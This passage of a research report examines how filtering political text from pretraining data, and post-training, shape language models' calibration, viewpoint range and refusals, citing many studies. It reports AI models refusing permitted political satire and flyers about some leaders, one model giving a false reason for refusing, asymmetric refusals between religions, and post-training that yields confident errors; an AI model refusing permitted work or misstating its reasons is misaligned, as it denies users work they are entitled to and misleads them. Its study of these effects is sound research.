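| State | Make the Chinese government's case as a supporter would | People familiar with the official position judge whether the answer is complete and fair, without knowing which model wrote it |
| Attribute | Read an unlabelled passage and say whose position it contains, and whether the writer endorses it or only reports it | Precision and recall, calculated separately for each government or party |
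| Rebut | Give the strongest replies to the case | Fact-checkers count errors, and judges check whether the replies address what supporters actually argue |

A filtered model could do well on one task and badly on another. If it can say who holds the position but states the position weakly, it probably learned about it mainly from critics. A moderator shouldn't rely on a model that can state the position but fails to recognise it in a passage. A model that rebuts a crude version of the argument may sound convincing to people who have never heard the real one.

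The attribution passages should include scripted articles, independent reporting on the same events, and critical essays that quote official statements, because models can easily mistake such essays for endorsements. Passages from other governments would show whether a model has become worse at recognising propaganda in general or only the kind that the developer removed. The developer could find some of these passages in Li, Haider and colleagues' collection of 118 million articles, which labels each outlet by how much control the state has over it. Because the labels apply to whole outlets, somebody would still have to read the passages. The labels also date from 2025, when the database behind them reclassified the agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled.

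Several precautions would make the results easier to interpret:

- **New passages.** *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) warns that models may have seen a well-known propaganda test during training. The developer should write new questions and use passages published after the corpus was collected.
- **No names.** The misinformation experiment in *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that models' accuracy changed when they were told a speaker's party. Each passage should appear once without its source and once with it, so that the developer can tell recognition of the argument from recognition of the name.
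- **No web search.** Rathi and Radford cite *Deep Ignorance*, an earlier filtering study in which models could still use removed knowledge if the prompt supplied it. A search engine could do the same and hide the effect of the filter.
- **Enough passages and repeated training.** Detecting a fall in recall from 75% to 65% with 80% probability takes about 330 target passages per model, or usually fewer if every model reads the same ones. The developer should also train each model more than once, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance.

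The developer could also examine the models' internal activity. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found a direction in one model's activity that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. Given one tweet from each party, it identifies which is which 94.5% of the time. If a filtered model still has such a direction but attributes passages badly, it can probably distinguish the two sides and may need only better post-training. If the direction is gone, the filter has probably removed something the model needs. However, a direction that separates tweets might be responding to slang or favourite topics, so this test can't replace the attribution task.

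The main obstacle is cost, because the full test probably needs larger models. Rathi and Radford found that their models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for medical exams even without filtering, and writing a good rebuttal is harder than answering a multiple-choice question. A developer could start with smaller models and measure how well each predicts unseen text by supporters, critics and reporters. If the filtered model did worse than the control only on supporters' text, the developer would have good reason to pay for the larger models and the full test.

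## Testing calibration and the range of viewpoints

Filtering one government's scripted news out of the pretraining data might leave a model's factual accuracy unchanged but make it more confident in its wrong answers. The model might also retain the facts but stop producing some opinions. Accuracy scores don't measure either change. Each needs its own test, and the two tests are easy to confuse because researchers use the word "calibration" for both.

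Calibration usually means how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 70% confidence, about seventy should be correct. But *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) also calls a model "well-calibrated" to a population if it gives each answer as often as that population does.

Calibration to the truth can conflict with matching the views of a population. Suppose 70% of a country's voters wrongly believe that unemployment rose last year. A model that matched the voters would give the wrong answer 70% of the time, while a model calibrated to the truth could give it that often only if it was uncertain about the answer. Calibration to the truth suits questions with a checkable answer, while comparison with a population suits questions like how high taxes should be.

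### Calibration on ten questions

The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|,

where *N* is the total number of answers, *n* is the number in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Here are ten answers from an imaginary model:

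| Question | Model's answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many seats does the US Senate have? | 100 | 97% | Yes |
| When did Hong Kong return to Chinese rule? | 1997 | 96% | Yes |
| When did Britain vote to leave the EU? | 2016 | 96% | Yes |
| When did Taiwan first elect its president directly? | 2000 | 94% | No (1996) |
| When did Finland join NATO? | 2022 | 92% | No (2023) |
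| When did Latvia adopt the euro? | 2014 | 72% | Yes |
| When did Ukraine sign the Budapest Memorandum? | 1994 | 71% | Yes |
| When did Germany's national minimum wage take effect? | 2013 | 67% | No (2015) |
| When did Mongolia adopt its current constitution? | 1992 | 52% | Yes |
| When did Switzerland join the United Nations? | 1999 | 48% | No (2002) |

The top five answers average 95% confidence, but only 60% are correct, a gap of 35 points. The next three average 70%, and two of them are correct, a gap of about 3 points. The last two average 50%, and one is correct, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.185.

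Ten questions are far too few for a real test. With ten equal bands of confidence, a common choice, the same answers would have scored 0.395, because several bands would hold only one answer, and accuracy in those bands can only be 0% or 100%.

ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model could be overconfident about facts that suit one party and underconfident about facts that suit the other, and its ECE wouldn't show the difference. Anyone testing a political filter should calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for the facts that suit each party.

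### Filtering, post-training and confidence

There seems to be no published controlled study of how political filtering affects calibration. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) comes close in design. It compares a model that rates emotion in text with a second version trained without the texts that named certain politicians. But it tests whether the ratings favour a political side, not whether the model's confidence is justified.

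The closest evidence on how filtering affects a model's confidence comes from a study of quality filtering. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference works. They report that strict filtering for educational value can preserve a model's accuracy in science while making its confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

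However, their measure is looser than ECE because it only checks whether a model was more confident on the benchmarks where it was more accurate. A model that was overconfident by 30 points on every benchmark would get a perfect score. They also found that the larger model's pattern of confidence changed more during fine-tuning, so a base model's calibration may be a poor guide to the finished assistant's.

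The effect of post-training is much better documented. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, mostly not about politics. It counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model gave it a probability of at least 95%.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained |
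|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

The post-trained models' lower accuracy and the chat format each explain part of the rise in ECE. But when the researchers removed the chat format in a test of three model families, the post-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

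Other recent work helps explain why. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning often rate confident ones higher, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

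The post-training method also affects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three related models and found that fine-tuning on example answers damaged calibration much less than training on pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning can even repair calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut the ECE of a small Qwen model from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas further reinforcement learning cut it only to 0.135.

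These effects are large enough to hide anything a political filter does. A developer should therefore measure calibration in both the filtered and unfiltered base models, give them identical post-training, and measure it again.

### Two hypotheses about deletion

**One-sided deletion could make a model overconfident about contested claims.** This hypothesis follows from the pretraining objective, which, as Sorensen and colleagues explain, encourages a model to give each answer in proportion to how often it appears in the corpus. Suppose 600 documents predict that a new tariff will raise prices and 400 predict that it won't. A base model that reproduced those proportions would give the first prediction a probability of 60%. If a filter deleted 300 of the 400 dissenting documents, that probability would rise to 600/700, or 86%, without any new evidence about tariffs.

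To test this, a developer needs predictions that were disputed when the corpus was collected and whose outcomes are now known. The control should be a model trained on a corpus with the same number of documents removed on the same subjects, drawn evenly from both sides. If the filtered model's confidence rose by more than its accuracy compared with the control, that would support the hypothesis. If accuracy rose just as much, the deleted side was probably wrong more often, and the filter did not harm calibration.

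**Deleting falsehoods could improve calibration**, though this is also untested. Suppose 80% of the documents about each of a hundred events are accurate. A model that always chose the majority's account would be right about all hundred but only 80% confident. If a filter raised the accurate share to 88%, the model's confidence would move closer to its accuracy. The gain could be greater where false accounts outnumber true ones, because deleting enough false accounts would correct the model's answer.

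Lower ECE on those events, with no loss of accuracy, would support this hypothesis, provided that a control model trained without an equal number of randomly chosen documents about them didn't improve as much. A developer would have to check the events independently, because a test based on the filter's labels would favor a model that matched them.

Both hypotheses could be true, and post-training could complicate either one. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects. A filter that removed most documents about a minor official would make that official more obscure. The base model might respond with low confidence, and post-training might then make it guess confidently.

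### Matching answers to a survey

For questions without a correct answer, the usual test compares a model with an opinion poll. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center. They recorded the probability that each of nine models gave to each option and compared the result with the public's answers. The score for one question is

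1 − *W* / (*K* − 1),

where *K* is the number of options and *W* is the average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one set into the other. A perfect match scores 1. For example, suppose a poll asks how much the government should do about housing costs:

| Answer | Public | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| A fair amount | 30% | 30% | 0% |
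| Not much | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Nothing | 10% | 15% | 0% |

To turn the public's answers into Model B's, 30% of them must move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. *W* is therefore 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, and Model B scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. For Model A, *W* is only 0.25, so it scores 0.92. Model B always gives the public's favourite answer, but it represents the public less well than Model A because it never gives the other answers.

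Santurkar and colleagues found something similar in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. An older base model, davinci, scored 0.77 for how well it matched the opinions of both liberals and very conservative people, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 and 0.66. The later model was closer to liberals, but it matched both groups less well than davinci because it had lost much of the variety within each group. Telling models to answer as a member of a particular group helped only modestly.

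Sorensen and colleagues got similar results from newer models. They measured the distance between models' answers and people's answers to an international set of survey questions, with 0 meaning identical answers. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents was 0.36 before post-training and 0.52 after. The distance between American and Japanese respondents was only 0.26, so even the base model was a poor substitute for a survey.

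All these models are now old, and their scores should not be applied to current ones. The tests themselves remain in wide use, according to Ziems and colleagues. So does Sorensen and colleagues' division of pluralism into three kinds, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts while adding that a tester must also say whose judgements count. Each kind suggests a different test for a filtered model:

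- **Overton pluralism** means setting out every reasonable view. The tester asks an open question about housing policy and counts which established positions the answer includes.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a requested perspective. The tester can use the "state" task described earlier, which asks for one side's case.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving answers in the same proportions as a population. The tester uses a survey.

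A filtered model could pass one test and fail another. It might, for example, list a small party's position but argue it badly when asked. Filters that remove minority groups' writing could have the same effect even if they don't target politics.

Post-training can widen the range of viewpoints again. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a small model to include several viewpoints in one answer. Such a model could list a view without having learned the best arguments for it, so testers should check how well it presents each position as well as how many it includes.

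Matching a survey isn't always desirable, because a model that reproduced the exact proportions would repeat common falsehoods and prejudices. Santurkar and colleagues warn developers not to treat their score as a target. To evaluate a filter, it is more useful to calculate how much the score differs between the filtered and unfiltered models for each party's supporters.

Surveys also miss omissions in longer answers. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, examined how 14 models described 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages. They counted refusals separately from silent omissions, such as leaving out accusations of genocide against Stalin. For some providers' models, such censorship appeared much more common for domestic figures than for foreign ones, and it rarely took both forms at once.

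They counted something as an omission only if enough of the other models mentioned it. This rule is practical, but it would miss a viewpoint that every developer had filtered out. A list of points drawn from the deleted documents would be a better standard for testing a filter.

### Two Chinese encyclopaedias

Government censorship created something close to a natural experiment on missing viewpoints. China has completely blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia since 2015, and most people there use Baidu Baike, an online encyclopaedia whose staff review every edit before publication. On sensitive subjects, its editors can cite only government media. It has no page called "June 4th Incident", a name for the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and an attempt to create a similar page produced an error.

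Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, used the same method to train word embeddings on each of the two sites, then compared them. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, here 300, based on the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts have similar lists. For each political term, the researchers subtracted its average similarity to a set of negative words from its average similarity to a set of positive words.

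They did this with two sets of words: one from themes in Chinese propaganda, such as stability and prosperity versus chaos and decline, and the other a general dictionary of praise and criticism. In the table, a negative number means Baidu Baike's associations were less favourable than Wikipedia's. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Terms about | Propaganda themes | General praise and criticism |
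|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06* |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27* | −0.33 |
| Protests and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09* |
| Surveillance | 0.09* | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50* |

*\* Not statistically significant in the direction that the researchers predicted.*

Most results fit the prediction, but one figure in the last row contradicts it. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about dissidents for the embeddings to form clear associations. It is 16 times as large as Chinese Wikipedia but has fewer links to two thirds of the 18 dissidents they checked. Deleting text about a person may therefore leave a model with weak associations for that person rather than negative ones.

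They then tested whether the difference affected a later task. They trained programs with each set of embeddings to classify news as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines, and tested the programs on about 12,000 headlines containing the political terms. Overall accuracy was almost the same. The best type of program scored 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia.

But the mistakes differed by subject. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, all three types of program rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. One program gave a negative rating to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan did. Ratings of headlines about surveillance did not clearly differ, and the gap for freedom was about a third as large in the most accurate type of program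 as in the simplest.

This is useful evidence that censored text can change a later system without changing its overall accuracy, but it can't isolate the effect of censorship. The two encyclopaedias differ in size, rules and contributors, and Yang and Roberts acknowledge that nobody can observe what Baidu Baike would have contained without censorship.

Waight and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment with scripted news and their comparison of answers across languages both support the general idea for modern models. For example, ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

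Neither result replicates the encyclopaedia comparison. Scripted news adds a government's view, while censorship mainly removes other people's views. A closer test of political filtering would be to train two modern models on the same encyclopaedia, removing the censored subjects for one of them.

### Refusals to criticise restrictive leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether laws against criticising governments are associated with what chatbots will write. In March 2026, the Board put seven requests to ten models from six companies. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against such criticism, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US do not.

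The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, repeated it five times, and got 13,524 usable responses. When they asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because the study covered only ten places.

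Grok 4 Fast never refused these requests. Llama 4 Maverick refused none about the permissive places and 30% about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% about the permissive places and 59% about the restrictive ones. It wrote all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles, but none about Xi Jinping. Some of its refusals included the claim that it didn't criticise any political leader.

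Other results make a simple bias towards authoritarian governments a less likely explanation. When models gave an opinion, they recommended supporting permissive governments more often than restrictive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, and 57% of those answers mentioned risk. Some refusals may therefore reflect concern for the user's safety, even though the user was in Australia.

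Local law can't fully explain the refusals either. Taiwan has strong protections for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above every other place with permissive speech laws. Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer about Turkey's president, despite Turkey's restrictive speech laws.

The study can't show which stage of training caused the refusals, because it examined only the finished models' outputs. A refusal to write a flyer about Thailand's king could come from a corpus with little criticism of him, from post-training that taught the model to avoid political risk, or from a company policy on insulting royalty.

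Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law when it refused, but the Board warns that models' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable. The Board suspects that training data produce the weaker differences and post-training the more consistent ones. This is plausible, but the Board's test can't establish it.

Comparing languages and model generations gives further evidence, though not proof, of where a model's political leanings come from. Walker and Timoneda (2024), in *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation*, found that GPT-3.5 gave more conservative answers in Polish than in Swedish. GPT-4 was more liberal overall, but the difference between languages persisted. They attribute that difference to the training data and the overall shift to OpenAI's later controls. But OpenAI could have changed both the training data and the controls between the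 two models.

To identify the stage responsible, a researcher would need to change one stage at a time. If a developer has released both a base model and its post-trained version, the researcher could give the base model the opening lines of a flyer criticizing each king and see how well it continues them. If the base model criticizes the Thai and British kings equally well but the post-trained version refuses only the Thai request, post-training is the likely cause. If the base model already does much worse on the Thai king, the corpus becomes a more likely cause. Confirming that would require training a second base model on the same corpus with more criticism of the Thai king added.

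## Choosing between filtering and intervention after training

A developer whose model favours one party can delete some of that party's text and pretrain a new model, or keep the corpus and train the existing model to treat the parties alike. Post-training can correct a slant that came from the corpus, so knowing which stage caused the slant doesn't settle the choice. Post-training can also introduce a slant, and Olmo 3's example answers lean further left than its corpus.

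| | Filtering the pretraining corpus | Changing the post-training |
|---|---|---|
| How lasting is the change? | Very lasting for specialised knowledge, unknown for opinions | Further training can weaken or undo it |
| How precise is it? | Usually removes whole documents, with all their facts | Can target one kind of answer, but may affect others |
| What does it cost? | Little to run once, but every new rule needs a new pretraining run | Little enough to repeat for each release |
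| Can the developer reverse it? | Only by training on the deleted text | Yes, by going back to the base model |
| Can outsiders see it? | Hardly, unless the developer publishes the data | Partly, by testing the model's answers |
| What else can it damage? | Knowledge of the subject and recognition of the deleted kind of text | Calibration and willingness to answer |

Most of the entries for filtering come from experiments on biology, medicine and toxic text, so the main uncertainty is whether the results hold for political text.

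### A filter for dangerous biology

The best evidence on how long a filter's effects last comes from models that anyone can download and retrain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter first searched each document in the corpus for key terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Only documents containing at least two of these terms went on to a small classifier. About 92% of the documents skipped the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. It took a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

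In the main part of pretraining, the researchers deleted every document that the list caught, 8.4% of the total, because they preferred removing too much to missing something. They used the classifier to spare harmless documents only in the last part of training, and only for some of the models.

When the filtered models rated each possible answer to a biology question separately, they did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, but they warn that deleting so much text might have effects that standard tests don't detect.

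The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest of those safeguards, scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, but it quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles.

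The filter did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

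Filtering doesn't stop a model from using text supplied in the prompt, which is mostly an advantage for political material. Someone who pastes in a party's manifesto presumably wants an accurate summary, and a model trained with circuit breaking might be unable to give one. The durability of filtering, however, becomes a risk. A weapons filter should be hard to undo, but if a political filter has deleted one party's columns by mistake, people would be right to try to restore them.

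The two-step design could also reduce the computation needed for political filtering. Classifying the deduplicated Olmo 3 pool with Ceron and colleagues' pair of large models would take about 3,000 processors running for a month. If a word list passed 8.4% of the documents to the models, the same processors would finish in two or three days. A political word list would probably have to pass on more, because words like "government" and "rights" appear in far more kinds of text than "pathogen" does.

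### Is a viewpoint more like knowledge or a habit?

Filtering has worked less well on toxic text than on biology. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on less harmful text, and then trained to be safe, were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with the harmful text left in. They suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small part of the corpus. It works less well for propensities, because a model needs no precise knowledge to insult someone or comply with a harmful request. Their examples of propensities include "aligning with a particular set of principles", which sounds a lot like a political outlook.

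They present this as speculation, and nobody seems to have tested it on political text. But it suggests asking whether a viewpoint comes from a small set of documents and whether expressing it takes precise knowledge.

Some parts of a viewpoint resemble knowledge because they make specific claims, as RT's story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine did. If only a few sites had carried such a story, a filter could probably keep a model from learning its details. The same is probably true of an obscure legal argument that only one side's lawyers make about a treaty.

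A general preference for one side is harder to filter out than laboratory methods. Partisan documents make up a smaller share of the main Olmo 3 corpus than O'Brien and colleagues deleted from theirs, but much of the remaining text quotes and discusses the same opinions, whereas news reports and biographies rarely mention laboratory methods. A list of official outlets would also miss many of the sites where state-coordinated wording appears.

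A model also needs very little knowledge to express a preference. A one-sentence instruction can make it argue for higher or lower taxes, but no instruction can make it recall a laboratory method it never learned. Preferences seem easier to change after pretraining too. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a planted brand preference from the largest model.

If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a political filter would more reliably weaken a model's ability to argue for a party than change which party the model favours. Most developers who want a fair model would prefer the opposite. Token filtering wouldn't solve this, because the two sides mostly use the same words.

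A developer could test this idea with a fairly simple experiment. It would fine-tune two models on one party's articles, one trained without those articles and one unfiltered, and count the steps until both favour the party equally. If the filtered model needed thousands more steps, the viewpoint would be hard to restore, like the biology, but if it caught up within a few hundred, the filter would have had little lasting effect on the preference.

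Existing work suggests that fine-tuning could quickly teach a filtered model the viewpoints removed from its pretraining data. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research by David Rozado in which light fine-tuning could move models to almost any position on the political spectrum. Rozado's models weren't pretrained on politically filtered data, so this evidence is only indirect.

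### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, one of the two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, gives an argument for keeping objectionable text. In the study, Harvard researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then applied several methods for reducing toxicity and scored the models' output from 0 to 100, where higher means more toxic.

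One method, steering, works on the model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers found directions in that activity that separate toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activity towards the harmless side. These are the scores on one of their two sets of prompts:

| Method | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
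| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding 4chan text made the model more toxic before treatment, but after treatment with any of the methods, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The difference was small for fine-tuning on example answers and large for steering.

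The model trained on 4chan posts also needed weaker steering. Steering can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which the researchers measured as a higher loss. Without steering, the clean model had a loss of 2.60. The 4chan model with weak steering had both a lower loss (2.65) and lower toxicity (16.3) than the clean model with strong steering (2.88 and 19.8). Developers would still face a trade-off, because strong steering of the 4chan model reduced toxicity the most but raised its loss to 3.23.

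The proposed explanation is that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so suppressing it affects those concepts less. In support of this, simple classifiers identified toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan posts than from that of the clean model. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level.

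The posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, so the models had trained on a great deal of political text. But because the researchers scored only toxicity, the results don't show whether the models' political preferences changed or became easier to correct.

There is some reason to expect a similar effect for politics. Tam found a direction in one model's activity that separates Republican from Democratic tweets, and a developer can steer along such a direction only if the model has learned it. If a model has never seen a government's talking points, it may also be harder to train it not to repeat them when a user supplies them.

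Toxic text is often easy to recognise from its vocabulary, while a scripted story about a farm policy may read like any other local news. Developers also generally want as little toxicity as possible, so more steering is better until it damages the model. A developer who wants political balance has to aim for a middle point, because steering past it would replace one slant with another.

The amounts are also hard to compare, because the 10% that worked best in the experiment is several times the share of state-coordinated documents in CulturaX's Chinese text. The study doesn't justify adding propaganda to a corpus, but it is a reason not to delete every example before checking how the deletion affects post-training, especially for crude propaganda that a model can easily learn to recognise.

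### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues developed a post-training method that directly targets political slant. They illustrate the problem with two GPT-5.5 responses, either of which might seem reasonable on its own. When asked to criticise Christianity, the model wrote a ten-part critique of the religion and its institutions. When asked to criticise Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter, more qualified critique of particular laws, movements and interpretations.

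Their test uses 50 pairs of topics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and gun rights. A model has to argue for and against each topic. One judge, a language model, compares the two answers and looks for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats for only one side. Another judge scores how fully each answer does what the user asked. Both scores matter because a model could be perfectly balanced by evading every request, or very helpful by adopting whatever slant the user wanted.

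The researchers first generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer for each topic, then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. On about 500 prompts, a judge placed each answer on a five-point scale between the two samples, and the reward was highest at the midpoint. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so an empty answer earned nothing even if it was balanced. On about 500 other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

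The last column below gives scores on a separate test of even-handedness that Anthropic published.

| Model | Balanced rhetoric | Helpfulness | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
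| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

This is a large improvement for about 1,000 prompts, and nobody had to label anything as left or right. The first two columns probably overstate the trained model's lead, because it was trained on the same list of techniques the judge used to test it. The last column is a fairer comparison, since Anthropic's prompts are quite different. The researchers also used one company's model as the judge in training and another's in testing, and report that the models' ranking stayed the same with other judges.

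The researchers' name for the score in the third column, "helpfulness consistency", is misleading because the score is an average over all answers. A model could score 50% by half-helping both sides or by fully helping one side and refusing the other. A developer should report the average for each side separately.

The definition of balance is harder to fix. If the left-leaning sample is more extreme than the right-leaning one, the model will learn a midpoint left of centre as neutral. Phan and colleagues checked for this but relied on samples written by a language model. They intend the method only for disputed questions. On a question of fact, the midpoint between a true account and a false one is partly false. Their topics are also American and Western, and they tested single answers rather than conversations.

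The method is easy to reverse. The researchers trained a small set of extra parameters and left the original ones unchanged, so a developer can restore the earlier model by removing the extra set. If the developer releases the original model for download, anyone else can also use it without the extra parameters.

Putting the instructions in the system prompt, the hidden text that a chatbot receives before each conversation, takes even fewer resources. Phan and colleagues tried this on Claude models with Anthropic's published instructions about even-handedness. The models' rhetoric became more balanced, but their helpfulness fell by about as much.

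### What the companies' scores measure

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the test behind the even-handedness scores. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for the Democrats' health policy and another to argue for the Republicans'. A language model judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In November 2025, scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%.

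Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more often.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic announced even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The machine-run site found no information on the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that result. It ran 36 pairs of mirrored prompts on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated the answers even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This is encouraging but imprecise, since even a perfect 36 is compatible with a true rate of about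 90%.

At this level, the choice of grader matters more than the differences between recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs when they graded the same answers, while human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar test. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

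A model can also score high for even-handedness and still be quite slanted. In Phan and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 scored 90% for even-handedness but only 38% for balanced rhetoric. Anthropic's test compares a model's answers with each other, so a model that argued both sides equally badly could pass. If a filter had removed both parties' best writing, this test might not detect the loss.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that asks each question in five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grader looks for five problems: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. The worst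 scores among the earlier models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Charged liberal questions pulled answers away from neutrality more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 200 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 2% of political responses showed signs of bias.

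None of these figures separates the effect of post-training from that of the corpus. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewards Claude for matching written character traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to tell from its answers whether it is conservative or liberal. This training probably accounts for much of its score, but Anthropic hasn't published a comparison with the same model trained without those traits. The system card's only detail about filtering is that Anthropic used several methods, "including deduplication and classification". Outsiders can rerun the published test, but they can't tell whether a political filter contributed to the result.

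### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

Post-training can also stop a model from stating things it knows. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China.

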